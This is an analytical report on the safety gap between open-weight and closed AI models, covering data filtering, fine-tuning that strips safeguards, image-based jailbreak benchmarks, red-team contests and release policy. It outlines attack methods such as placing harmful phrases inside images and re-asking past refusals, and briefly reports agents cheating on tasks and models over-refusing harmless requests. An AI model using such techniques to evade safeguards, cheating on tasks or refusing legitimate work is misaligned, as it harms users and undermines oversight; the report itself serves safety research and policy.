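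Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics and had little effect on their scores on unrelated tests. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those added safeguards, but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

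O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't a large amount. The run took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to do it could run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 building the public datasets and tests used in the study, which cover only relatively safe stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

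Filtering training data seems to work for specific technical knowledge but not for general behaviour. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models didn't become reliably harder to misuse. Similarly, a model can work out how to open the lock on a neighbour's front door from what it learned about locksmiths, hardware and home repair, and no filter could remove all of that without ruining the model for ordinary users.

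Computer hacking also depends on skills that developers want to keep. Moonshot removed hacking-related material before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it cut both training text and practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

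| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. General progress in coding had raised hacking ability far more than the removal lowered it.

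Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The removal did put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model on this test. It is unclear from the figures how much retraining would restore the lost 9.5 points, but it might not take much if the model kept the general skills and lost only practice in applying them.

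The results of filtering also vary between developers. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where it was ineffective, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters to explain why some work and others fail.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model can use information in its prompt even if it never learned that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, each based on the summary of a research paper. Their filtered models did poorly on the questions alone but well when given the summary, much like the unfiltered models. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the summary, but none of the defences, even in combination, withstood hostile fine-tuning together with the supplied text.

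Users can also give a vision-language model the text as an image, such as a photographed page or a labelled diagram. Current models treat writing in a picture much like typed writing, so filtering would probably fail here as it did with the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues call for tests on multimodal models, but the models they tested accepted only text.

Filtering may work better when an image shows a problem but not its answer. For example, someone might photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. The photo would show equipment and perhaps an odd colour, but interpreting them takes knowledge that a filtered model may lack. A user who has a document with the answer also gains less from the model, since they could read it themselves. Filtering could therefore still protect against people who don't know what they are missing, while doing little against someone who has the right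 papers and needs help understanding them.

To get even this benefit, the developer would also have to filter the image data, because a text search for specialist terms misses them in scanned pages and charts. If the developer adds vision after the text training, unfiltered images could teach the model some of what the text filter kept out. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which reads images natively, according to the Beijing city government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). But Moonshot's published results cover only hacking.

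### Testing an altered copy before release

A developer that can't prevent others from altering its model can still test how dangerous the altered model could be. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned private copies of this text-only model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes two versions, one trained on biological threat tasks with access to a web browser and the other trained on hacking challenges. The browser was important because it let the first version look up facts it hadn't learned, as a real user could.

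Both altered copies of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in either field. In biology, the altered gpt-oss might have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

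This kind of test is more informative than a refusal rate because it measures what a capable attacker could get from the model. OpenAI also has better training tools than most attackers, so its result is less likely than a small team's to underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Few other developers have run such tests. A year later, Casper and colleagues named gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model with a reported test of this kind. The developers of Apertus 1.5, a much less capable model, have since run a related check.

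The test doesn't change the model. An altered gpt-oss that stays below "High" in biology and hacking can still help with fraud, harassment or smaller attacks, which the test didn't cover. A similar test of a vision-language model would also need image tasks, such as diagnosing a problem from a photograph.

Comparing a new model only with those already available can also hide cumulative gains. If four successive releases each score 5 points above the best existing open-weight model, each looks like a small step, but together they raise the best score by 20 points. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level avoids this if the developer keeps to it.

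The result also depends on the methods and tools available when OpenAI ran the test. If someone later finds a better way to train gpt-oss for harmful work, or connects it to better software, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't withdraw the weights.

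## Whether the gap is narrowing

On ordinary harmful requests with images, the best open-weight models have become much safer since 2023 and now score about as well as most closed models. It is unclear how much the average gap has shrunk, because no test has followed both groups over those years with the same prompts and judge. One study attacked successive models with the same image prompts and found a much smaller gap the second time, but mostly because the closed models got worse. There is no sign that altered open-weight models have become safer. Open-weight models are catching up in capability, so even an unchanged safety gap now has larger consequences.

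The gap was about 26 percentage points among models from 2024 and 5 to 10 points in recent tests. Those figures come from different prompts, judges and mixes of models, so they can't show that the gap fell.

### MM-SafetyBench since 2023

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced the closest thing to a long-running record, the image test in *MM-SafetyBench*. They had GPT-4 write questions that a model should decline, then moved the key phrase of each into a picture. For example, the typed request might ask for the steps to make "this product", while the image names or shows the product. Some later studies class this as a jailbreak, but it involves no false story or persuasion, so it is closer to an ordinary harmful request than most attacks are.

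The original study tested 12 open-weight models and no closed ones, so it provides a 2023 baseline for open-weight models but no measure of the gap to compare with later results.

That starting point is also inflated. Five of the test's 13 topics are legal, financial and health advice, political lobbying and government decisions. To count as safe on these topics, a model had to say it wasn't certified to give professional advice and add a warning, or avoid giving a political opinion. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed 97% to 100% of the time on these five topics. Its published attack success rate of 72.1% falls to 55.6% if we average only the other eight topics, such as fraud and malware.

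Later studies changed the setup in other ways. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) compared attacks and defences on older open-weight models, and *Contextual Image Attack* (2025) used a small version of the test with a different scoring rule. The table also includes the three 2026 comparisons discussed earlier.

| Model | Tested by | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all topics | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 72.1% |
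| LLaVA-1.5-7B, eight topics | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | *MMJ-Bench*, 2024 | 27% |
| InternVL2.5-78B, five topics | *Contextual Image Attack*, 2025 | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Apertus comparison, 2026 | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Apertus comparison, 2026 | 18.0% |

The improvement from LLaVA-1.5 to Gemma 4 could be 54, 38 or 9 points, depending on which LLaVA-1.5 figure one starts from. The two LLaVA-1.5 figures that cover all of its answers differ by 45 points, more than most claimed improvements. A trend line through this table would mostly reflect changes in how researchers ran the test.

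The instructions that come with a prompt can affect safety more than the model's generation does. When Liu and colleagues added one sentence telling LLaVA-1.5 to refuse unsafe questions and explain why, the model's attack success rate on a smaller version of the test fell from 77% to 16%.

Some other early models were safe only by accident. IDEFICS, for example, wrote irrelevant answers, so a trend that starts from it would understate later progress.

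Progress is clearest on illegal activity. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 77% of requests on that topic in 2023. In the 2025 test, the open-weight InternVL2.5-78B and two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered none. That test had only ten questions on illegal activity and used stricter scoring, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 77% to zero. Across all 57 questions, which covered five topics, GPT-4o-mini answered 11%, Gemini 25% and InternVL2.5 32%. The closed models still did better, though Gemini and InternVL2.5 differed by only four questions.

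### Successive models in the same test

Comparing two generations of a model within one study avoids most of these problems. Four studies, each using one judge and one set of prompts, have compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

| Study | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 42.3% | 38.6% | 3.7 points |
| Lingua-SafetyBench, average of small models | 46.5% | 31.3% | 15.2 points |
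| Apertus comparison | 42.4% | 22.0% | 20.4 points |
| MMJailBench, with jailbreak wording | 59.5% | 19.8% | 39.6 points |

In all four sources, the newer Qwen models are safer, so that claim is well supported, but estimates of the improvement differ by a factor of ten.

Progress has varied by developer. In MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 72.2% of the time against Z.ai's GLM-4.1V and 78.4% of the time against its larger successor, GLM-4.6V. *CSR-Bench* (2026), which tests harm that arises from combining text and images, ranked Qwen3-VL-8B first for safety, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro. But InternVL3-8B, from 2025, ranked near the bottom with LLaVA-1.5, which is about a year and a half older. A recent open-weight model may therefore still be little safer than those of 2023.

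This evidence covers only changes in open-weight models. Closed models may have improved just as much over the same period, and these studies mostly include one version of each closed model. Researchers would have to test old and new models of both kinds to tell whether the gap is narrowing.

### Human testers and two generations of models

Researchers at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, tested four families of models twice with the same prompts. For the first round, described in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 people experienced in attacking AI models wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with an image. Other people then rated how harmful each answer was, without knowing which model had produced it. The second round, described in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested a later model from each family.

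| Attack success rate | Images, first round | Images, second round | Text, first round | Text, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 9% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Large | 61% | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Omni | 47% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

Pixtral is the only family here whose weights were public in both rounds, since Alibaba offered Qwen VL Plus only as a service. With images, the gap between Pixtral and the average of GPT and Claude fell from 54 points to 27. Pixtral's improvement accounts for 11 points of the drop, and the other 16 come from the closed models getting worse. With text, the gap fell only from 42 points to 37.

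This is the best evidence that a gap has narrowed on images. Its most serious weakness is that the improvement may come from model size rather than from progress between generations, since Mistral released Pixtral Large about two months after Pixtral 12B and it is roughly ten times as large. The evidence also covers only one model family, which is too few to represent open-weight models.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The main text of *Alignment Drift* gives first-round rates with images of 72% for Pixtral, 7% for GPT-4o and under 3% for Claude, but its appendix gives the figures in the table. The appendix is more credible because it matches the overall rates and the pattern for Qwen that Van Doren and Ford had already reported. Both sets of figures show the gap narrowing, though the main text's would mean it narrowed even more.

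Fewer refusals explain the closed models' decline in safety better than stricter raters do. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright much less often than their predecessors, and a model that answers more prompts has more chances to write something a rater considers harmful. The two rounds had different raters, 17 people in the first and 12 in the second, but a stricter second group would probably have raised all the rates with images, and those of Pixtral and Qwen fell.

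Some of that harm may be slight. The Appen team counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any harmful content, while Wang and colleagues counted only answers that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm. This may partly explain why GPT-5's attack success rate was 27% in the Appen study and 2.2% in MMJailBench. If the newer closed models gave more mildly harmful answers and fewer seriously harmful ones, their rate in the Appen study could still rise.

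### Newer attacks on newer models

MMJailBench tested all its open-weight models on the same prompts, so they can be roughly compared by release date. If GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5 are counted as open-weight, the average attack success rate is 62% for the four models released between January and July 2025 and 47% for the six released later. This suggests that open-weight models are becoming harder to attack, although rates in the later group range from 20% to 78%.

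The same relabelling gives averages of 53% for all the open-weight models and 32% for the closed ones, a gap of 20 points. In the Fudan-led report seven months earlier, the open-weight Qwen3-VL beat the closed average under attack by 4 points. MMJailBench has many more open-weight models, most of them small, and uses different attacks, so the 24-point difference between the two results doesn't mean the gap widened by that much.

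Old attacks can also make progress look greater than it is. FigStep, a test from 2023, places harmful instructions inside a picture. In MMJ-Bench, its attacks succeeded against the original Qwen-VL 42% of the time. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), which used a stricter definition of success, they succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B only about 3% of the time. But a newer set of image attacks in the same study succeeded against that model about 30% of the time, and 39% of those prompts worked at least once in three tries. Developers have had years to train against the older attack, deliberately or not. A fair comparison over time would need attacks that are equally new to each generation of models.

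Closed models are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. An automated attacker in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) succeeded on 79% to 83% of MM-SafetyBench prompts against three closed models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

The largest recent attack data come from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company that runs public contests to break models. In its November 2026 contest, reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. NVIDIA's open-weight vision-language model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst of the 24 ranked models, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra did best, at 0.3%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 70% for Nemotron and 3% for Terra.

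The rates show that a large gap remains between the best closed service and at least one new open-weight vision-language model. The 11-point difference is between the extremes of the ranking, so it isn't an average gap between open-weight and closed models. The rates also combine attempts with images and attempts with text alone.

### The newest text and agent tests

More recent evidence covers text and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). None of it measures safety with images, and it is mixed on whether the gap is narrowing.

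In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the safety non-profit SaferAI had tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially harmful biology tasks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

GLM-5.1, the previous version, had done very well in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated work situations. In each, a simulated user pressed the agent to do something unsafe, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection was outstanding. Both Claude models acted unsafely less than 10% of the time. GLM-5.1 came next, ahead of closed models including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao Seed 1.6. The open-weight Llama 3.3 was worst, at over 80%, but two closed models exceeded 70%.

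The two GLM results are compatible, because an agent can be careful about permissions and inspections and still treat a hacking exercise as legitimate technical work. GLM-5.1 also refused 94% of improper requests on AIR-Bench, where the improper purpose is usually obvious. Nobody gave both versions the same test, so the results don't show that Z.ai's models became less safe from one version to the next.

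Jia and colleagues tested two model versions from some developers. The closed Gemini 3 Flash was substantially safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro was safer than DeepSeek-V3.2. Since both developers improved, it is unclear whether the gap between them narrowed.

Filters can widen the gap even when the models don't change. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updated an older text test and used the same judge for the old and new prompts. On the new English prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.56 out of 1, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00. Moderation blocked every prompt before it reached the two newer models, so their higher scores aren't evidence of better training. Among models whose scores didn't come entirely from moderation, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

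An open-weight developer could catch up on refusals by training a model that also refuses more harmless requests, which users wouldn't welcome. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 language models on text, leaving the services' filters on. Models with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more, and one model scored 99.3 for safety but refused a third of harmless requests.

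Deniz and colleagues also identified a risk for small models, which developers often train on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. When developers left out a step in which the small model learns from its own attempts, its score for resisting confusing wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6. That score doesn't measure refusals, but the drop shows that a small model can acquire a large model's skills without its reliability. The safety gap could therefore close for flagship models but persist for the small ones that people can run at home.

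Two new projects may eventually show whether the gap is narrowing. Artificial Analysis keeps a live leaderboard for its text-based safety index, and Gray Swan runs private tests on each new release. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), which covers Gray Swan's launch, reports that open-weight models fared worst as autonomous agents. Closed models also varied greatly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

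Open-weight agents differ from each other at least as much. The evaluation company Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the models carried out about 15% of the requests on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Arena hasn't yet tested closed models this way, so these results can't show a gap, but future tests can be compared with them.

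### No sign of progress on altered weights

For altered models, the gap would narrow if refusals became harder to remove. No study seems to have altered successive generations of a vision-language model by the same method, so the trend for images is unknown. For text, the most effective alterations already made models answer nearly every dangerous request, and the defences developers have added since have mostly failed.

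Safer releases can therefore widen the modification gap. If someone could alter either Qwen model until it answered 95% of harmful requests, the gap would be about 53 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 73 for Qwen3-VL, based on their default rates in the Apertus comparison.

### A shorter lag in capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

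The two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on only two open-weight models, so the evidence for a shorter lag is moderate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a different measure and puts the later GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December 2026, but Amazon Ergo, also open-weight, was 177 days behind. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

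An example shows why the lag affects how much the safety gap matters. Suppose a closed service answers 5% of dangerous requests and an open-weight model answers 25%, a constant gap of 20 percentage points. The closed model can complete 80% of the tasks involved. The open-weight model can complete only 40% at first, but 72% later as it catches up.

| Share of dangerous requests that get working help | Closed service | Open-weight model | Difference |
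|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag | 5% × 80% = 4% | 25% × 40% = 10% | 6 points |
| Short lag | 5% × 80% = 4% | 25% × 72% = 18% | 14 points |

The difference in how often the models give help that works more than doubles, even though neither model refuses less often. If someone modifies the open-weight model to answer 95% of requests, the figure rises from 38% to 68%.

The lag also determines how much time defenders have to prepare. When a closed model first shows a new hacking skill, its developer can filter requests, watch accounts and let security teams use the model first. Those protections no longer help once an open-weight model has the same skill. If a software supplier needs six months to fix the weaknesses a new closed model reveals, an eight-month lag leaves two months to spare, but a four-month lag could give attackers an unfiltered model two months before the fix is ready.

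Refusals in recent open-weight models would do little to extend that time. AISI's testers met hardly any, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, asking again a few times got past the refusal. Repeated attempts are also cheap. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far into the network.

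## What the evidence implies for open release policy

Weak refusals, missing filters and removable safeguards need different rules. Because some developers do too little safety training, a model should have to pass a minimum safety test that includes images before release. The companies that host or deploy a model should be mainly responsible for adding missing filters. Limits on release make sense only for models that would be dangerous if someone altered them.

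The rules in place in December 2026 mostly use other criteria. US pre-release testing excludes open-weight models, EU duties depend largely on how much computing went into training, and neither sets a minimum standard for refusing harmful requests that include images.

### Two models for comparing the rules

Suppose a developer wants to release a small vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. It answers 40% of dangerous requests, but its knowledge is so limited that only 10% of those answers would help the person asking. Another developer has a frontier-scale model that answers 5% of such requests, and 80% of its answers would help. Anyone with the weights can alter either model until it answers 95% of them.

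| Dangerous requests that get working help | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 40% × 10% = 4% | 5% × 80% = 4% |
| After alteration | 95% × 10% = 9.5% | 95% × 80% = 76% |

The two models are equally harmful as released, but only the small one would fail a test of refusals. After alteration, the large model gives working help eight times as often as the small one. Retraining the small model to refuse as well as the large one would cut its rate of working help as released to 0.5%, but the rate after alteration would stay at 9.5%.

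These invented figures apply to harms that need expertise, such as weapons or hacking. Writing a threatening message or encouraging someone to hurt themselves takes no special knowledge, so for those harms the small model's poor refusals matter much more than the table suggests.

### Safety tests with images

A minimum test would have to cover the finished vision-language model, since a language model that reliably refuses harmful requests may stop doing so after a developer adds vision. The same test would detect both this loss and inadequate safety training. It should present harmful requests as typed text, as writing inside a picture and as scenes without words, because refusal rates differ so much between these formats. It should also include harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, such as the biscuit tin, to detect over-refusal.

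Many small teams could comply with a safety requirement. Repairing LLaVA's safety took less than an hour on two processors, and the training data is public. Setting a fair pass mark is harder. Two studies put Qwen3-VL-8B's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench at 22.0% and 38.6%, so the model would pass a 30% limit in one study and fail it in the other. A regulator would have to specify the prompts, settings and judge model, and keep some prompts secret so that developers couldn't train on them. People would also need to read a sample of answers, because a weak model can pass by misreading the pictures.

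The small model would fail this test until its developer retrained it, and the large one would pass. Retraining would protect people who use the small model as released, including businesses that never think about safety settings, but the test would do nothing about altered copies of either model.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

A developer can ship a guard model with its weights, but only the company running the model can make sure the guard is switched on, log use, and ban accounts. A rule for public services could therefore require the host or deployer to screen requests and answers, and to respond to repeated attempts at misuse.

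Requiring services to block everything a filter flags would be a mistake, because a filter like Llama Guard 4 would block far more harmless answers than harmful ones. Requiring them to measure and publish how often their filters miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones would let them handle flagged answers less severely, such as by sending them to a second check.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered going much further with Chinese models in 2025. An executive order would have let US companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Liability would give hosts a strong reason to test the models. But no host could honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so the order might have effectively banned hosting for all but the most confident companies.

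Unlike hosts that run models, websites that distribute weights only supply the file. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carries thousands of versions with their safeguards deliberately removed. Taking those down would make them harder to find, though copies would survive elsewhere and some researchers have good reasons to study them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by distributors and governments could contribute to an attack.

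### Thresholds, staged release and withholding

A capability threshold addresses the problem that refusal tests miss. The developer alters a private copy of the model, measures how much help it gives, and compares the result with a limit set in advance. In the example, the large model would probably exceed a sensible limit and the small one would not, even though it refuses poorly.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss, but Petropoulos and colleagues object that the company relied on internal standards and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Petropoulos and colleagues instead propose tiers shared across developers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Under this system, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

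Verified access has an obvious weakness, since one leak makes the weights public. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%,

and with 200 it is about 87%. Verification may therefore work for a small group of researchers but not for a whole industry. Letting verified users run the model on a controlled server avoids handing out the file, but gives up some of the freedom and privacy of open weights.

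Staged release has already happened without a law requiring it. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai did release the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a multimodal model with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT license. A delay helps most with hacking, because defenders can use the time to remove the danger with a software update. A delay doesn't make knowledge about biological weapons harmless, so a developer worried about that would need a stronger justification for releasing the weights at all.

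Withholding the large model's weights keeps the rate of working help near 4%, or lower with good filters, instead of 76%. It also prevents everything people could have done with those weights. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the wider arguments about open release.

### The case for restriction

An argument for restricting a particular release needs all of these premises:

- people can cheaply remove the model's safeguards;
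- the altered model gives dangerous help that people couldn't already get;
- nobody can reverse the release;
- a restriction would keep that help from at least some people who would misuse it;
- the harm avoided is worth more than the benefits lost.

There is strong evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply, at least for text. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Researchers have tested far fewer altered models with images, so a claim that these models give dangerous help in response to photographs would need more evidence.

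The second premise concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. This depends heavily on which existing models the release is compared with. The US government's CAISI (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that GLM-5.2 had hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months earlier, so GLM-5.2 added little new ability compared with closed models. But Claude came with safeguards its developer could enforce, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 therefore probably did add to what people could already run unsupervised.

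Closed models aren't perfectly safe either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker can get the same help from a closed model, withholding another model's weights protects less, at least until the closed model's developer fixes the jailbreak.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by an open-weight DeepSeek model. The case shows that the danger is more than hypothetical, but not how much difference the model made. If the attacker could have done the same with older software or a jailbroken closed model, we can learn little from the breaches about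 the marginal risk of open release.

Both sides accept that release is hard to reverse. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose 25 signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, concedes that the original developer loses control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They disagree about what follows. Suppose waiting three months means losing 3 units of benefit, and there is a 5% chance that testing in those months reveals a danger that would cause 100 units of harm. Waiting then prevents 5 units of harm on average, which is more than the benefit lost. If the worst realistic harm is only 10 units, as it might be for the small model, waiting prevents 0.5 units on average and isn't worthwhile. Irreversibility is a reason to be more careful with dangerous models, but it doesn't justify delaying every release by itself.

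Restriction also has to change who can get the capability. If one American company withholds a model and a Chinese company publishes its equal four months later, the restriction delays access by four months. That delay may still be valuable if software suppliers use it to fix weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese organisations developing open-weight language models, so persuading one or two to stop would not be enough. But every developer can use the excuse that someone else will release anyway, so accepting it would mean no developer ever holds back.

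Testing alone can't settle the last premise, which also requires a judgement about how to weigh a small chance of a very large harm against many ordinary benefits, and about who should bear the risk.

### The case for openness

For vision-language safety, research access is the best-supported benefit of open release. Liu, Shang and colleagues could measure how a blank image shifted LLaVA's hidden states only because they had the weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues also needed weights to find and switch off the neurons behind refusals. Much of what researchers know about why adding vision weakens safety comes from work on open-weight models, most of it on small ones. The need for research access is therefore a strong argument for releasing an 8-billion-parameter model, but a weaker one for releasing a frontier-scale model, unless the larger model fails in ways that small ones don't.

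Privacy matters particularly with images because one photograph can contain a face, an address and someone's medical condition. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' pictures to another company. It needs a model that is good enough for its task, not the most capable one, so as small models improve, privacy becomes less of a reason to release the most dangerous models.

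The signatories of Nvidia's letter argue that open weights lower prices and let customers avoid dependence on one supplier. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument because it sells the chips that run these models, but businesses do choose open weights because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the same low prices can lead companies to depend on Chinese models that are then expensive to replace. It also says some newer licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Open weights can't prevent dependence if customers need a developer's next model and the developer changes its terms.

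If a handful of companies control all advanced AI, they can decide who uses it as well as what it costs, and a fault or breach at one company can affect everyone who relies on it. Open release spreads the ability to use a model more than the ability to make one, because training a frontier-scale model still takes resources that few organisations have. Open release also gives some power to criminals. Other remedies for concentration, such as public computing or rules on fair access to closed services, are therefore worth considering too.

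### Papadatos and Delangue on defence

Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, and Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Delangue thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion letter about what appears to be the same incident, says that guardrails prevented closed models from helping the defenders.

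Refusal training has a serious drawback for security work. Defenders have to examine malicious code and ask how attacks work, much as attackers do, so a model trained to refuse suspicious requests may refuse both. Open weights solve this for defenders who can run them, but a closed developer could also give trusted security teams a less restricted version of its model.

Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware crew that can change tactics in a week could try a dozen new ones in the three months a hospital might need to install a defence. The disagreement is partly about facts, and researchers could narrow it by measuring how long organisations take to adopt AI defences, how often those defences stop a changed attack, and how many successful attacks use open-weight models.

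Their positions would probably still differ even if they agreed on those numbers. Papadatos says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which requires the developer to show that a model isn't too dangerous. The letter that Hugging Face signed calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves others to show the danger first. Delangue's company can defend itself with a downloaded model, but many hospitals can't. How much risk to put on slow defenders for the sake of capable ones is a question of values. They may disagree little about the small model, since Papadatos objects to dangerous capabilities and it has few.

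### The United States leaves open weights out

President Trump signed the order behind the current US testing framework, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

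The exemption for open-weight models comes from the framework that officials wrote after the order, not from the order's text. The White House didn't plan to publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also report the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

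The framework fits the two example models badly. It excludes the small one, which is reasonable for a test of hacking ability. It also excludes the large one if the developer publishes the weights, even though its altered version gives working help 76% of the time. If the developer kept the model closed, it would give working help 4% of the time, and the government could review it before release. Exempting open-weight models may make sense as a way to support competition, but it leaves irreversible releases unreviewed. The test also covers only hacking, so it would miss other dangers even without the exemption.

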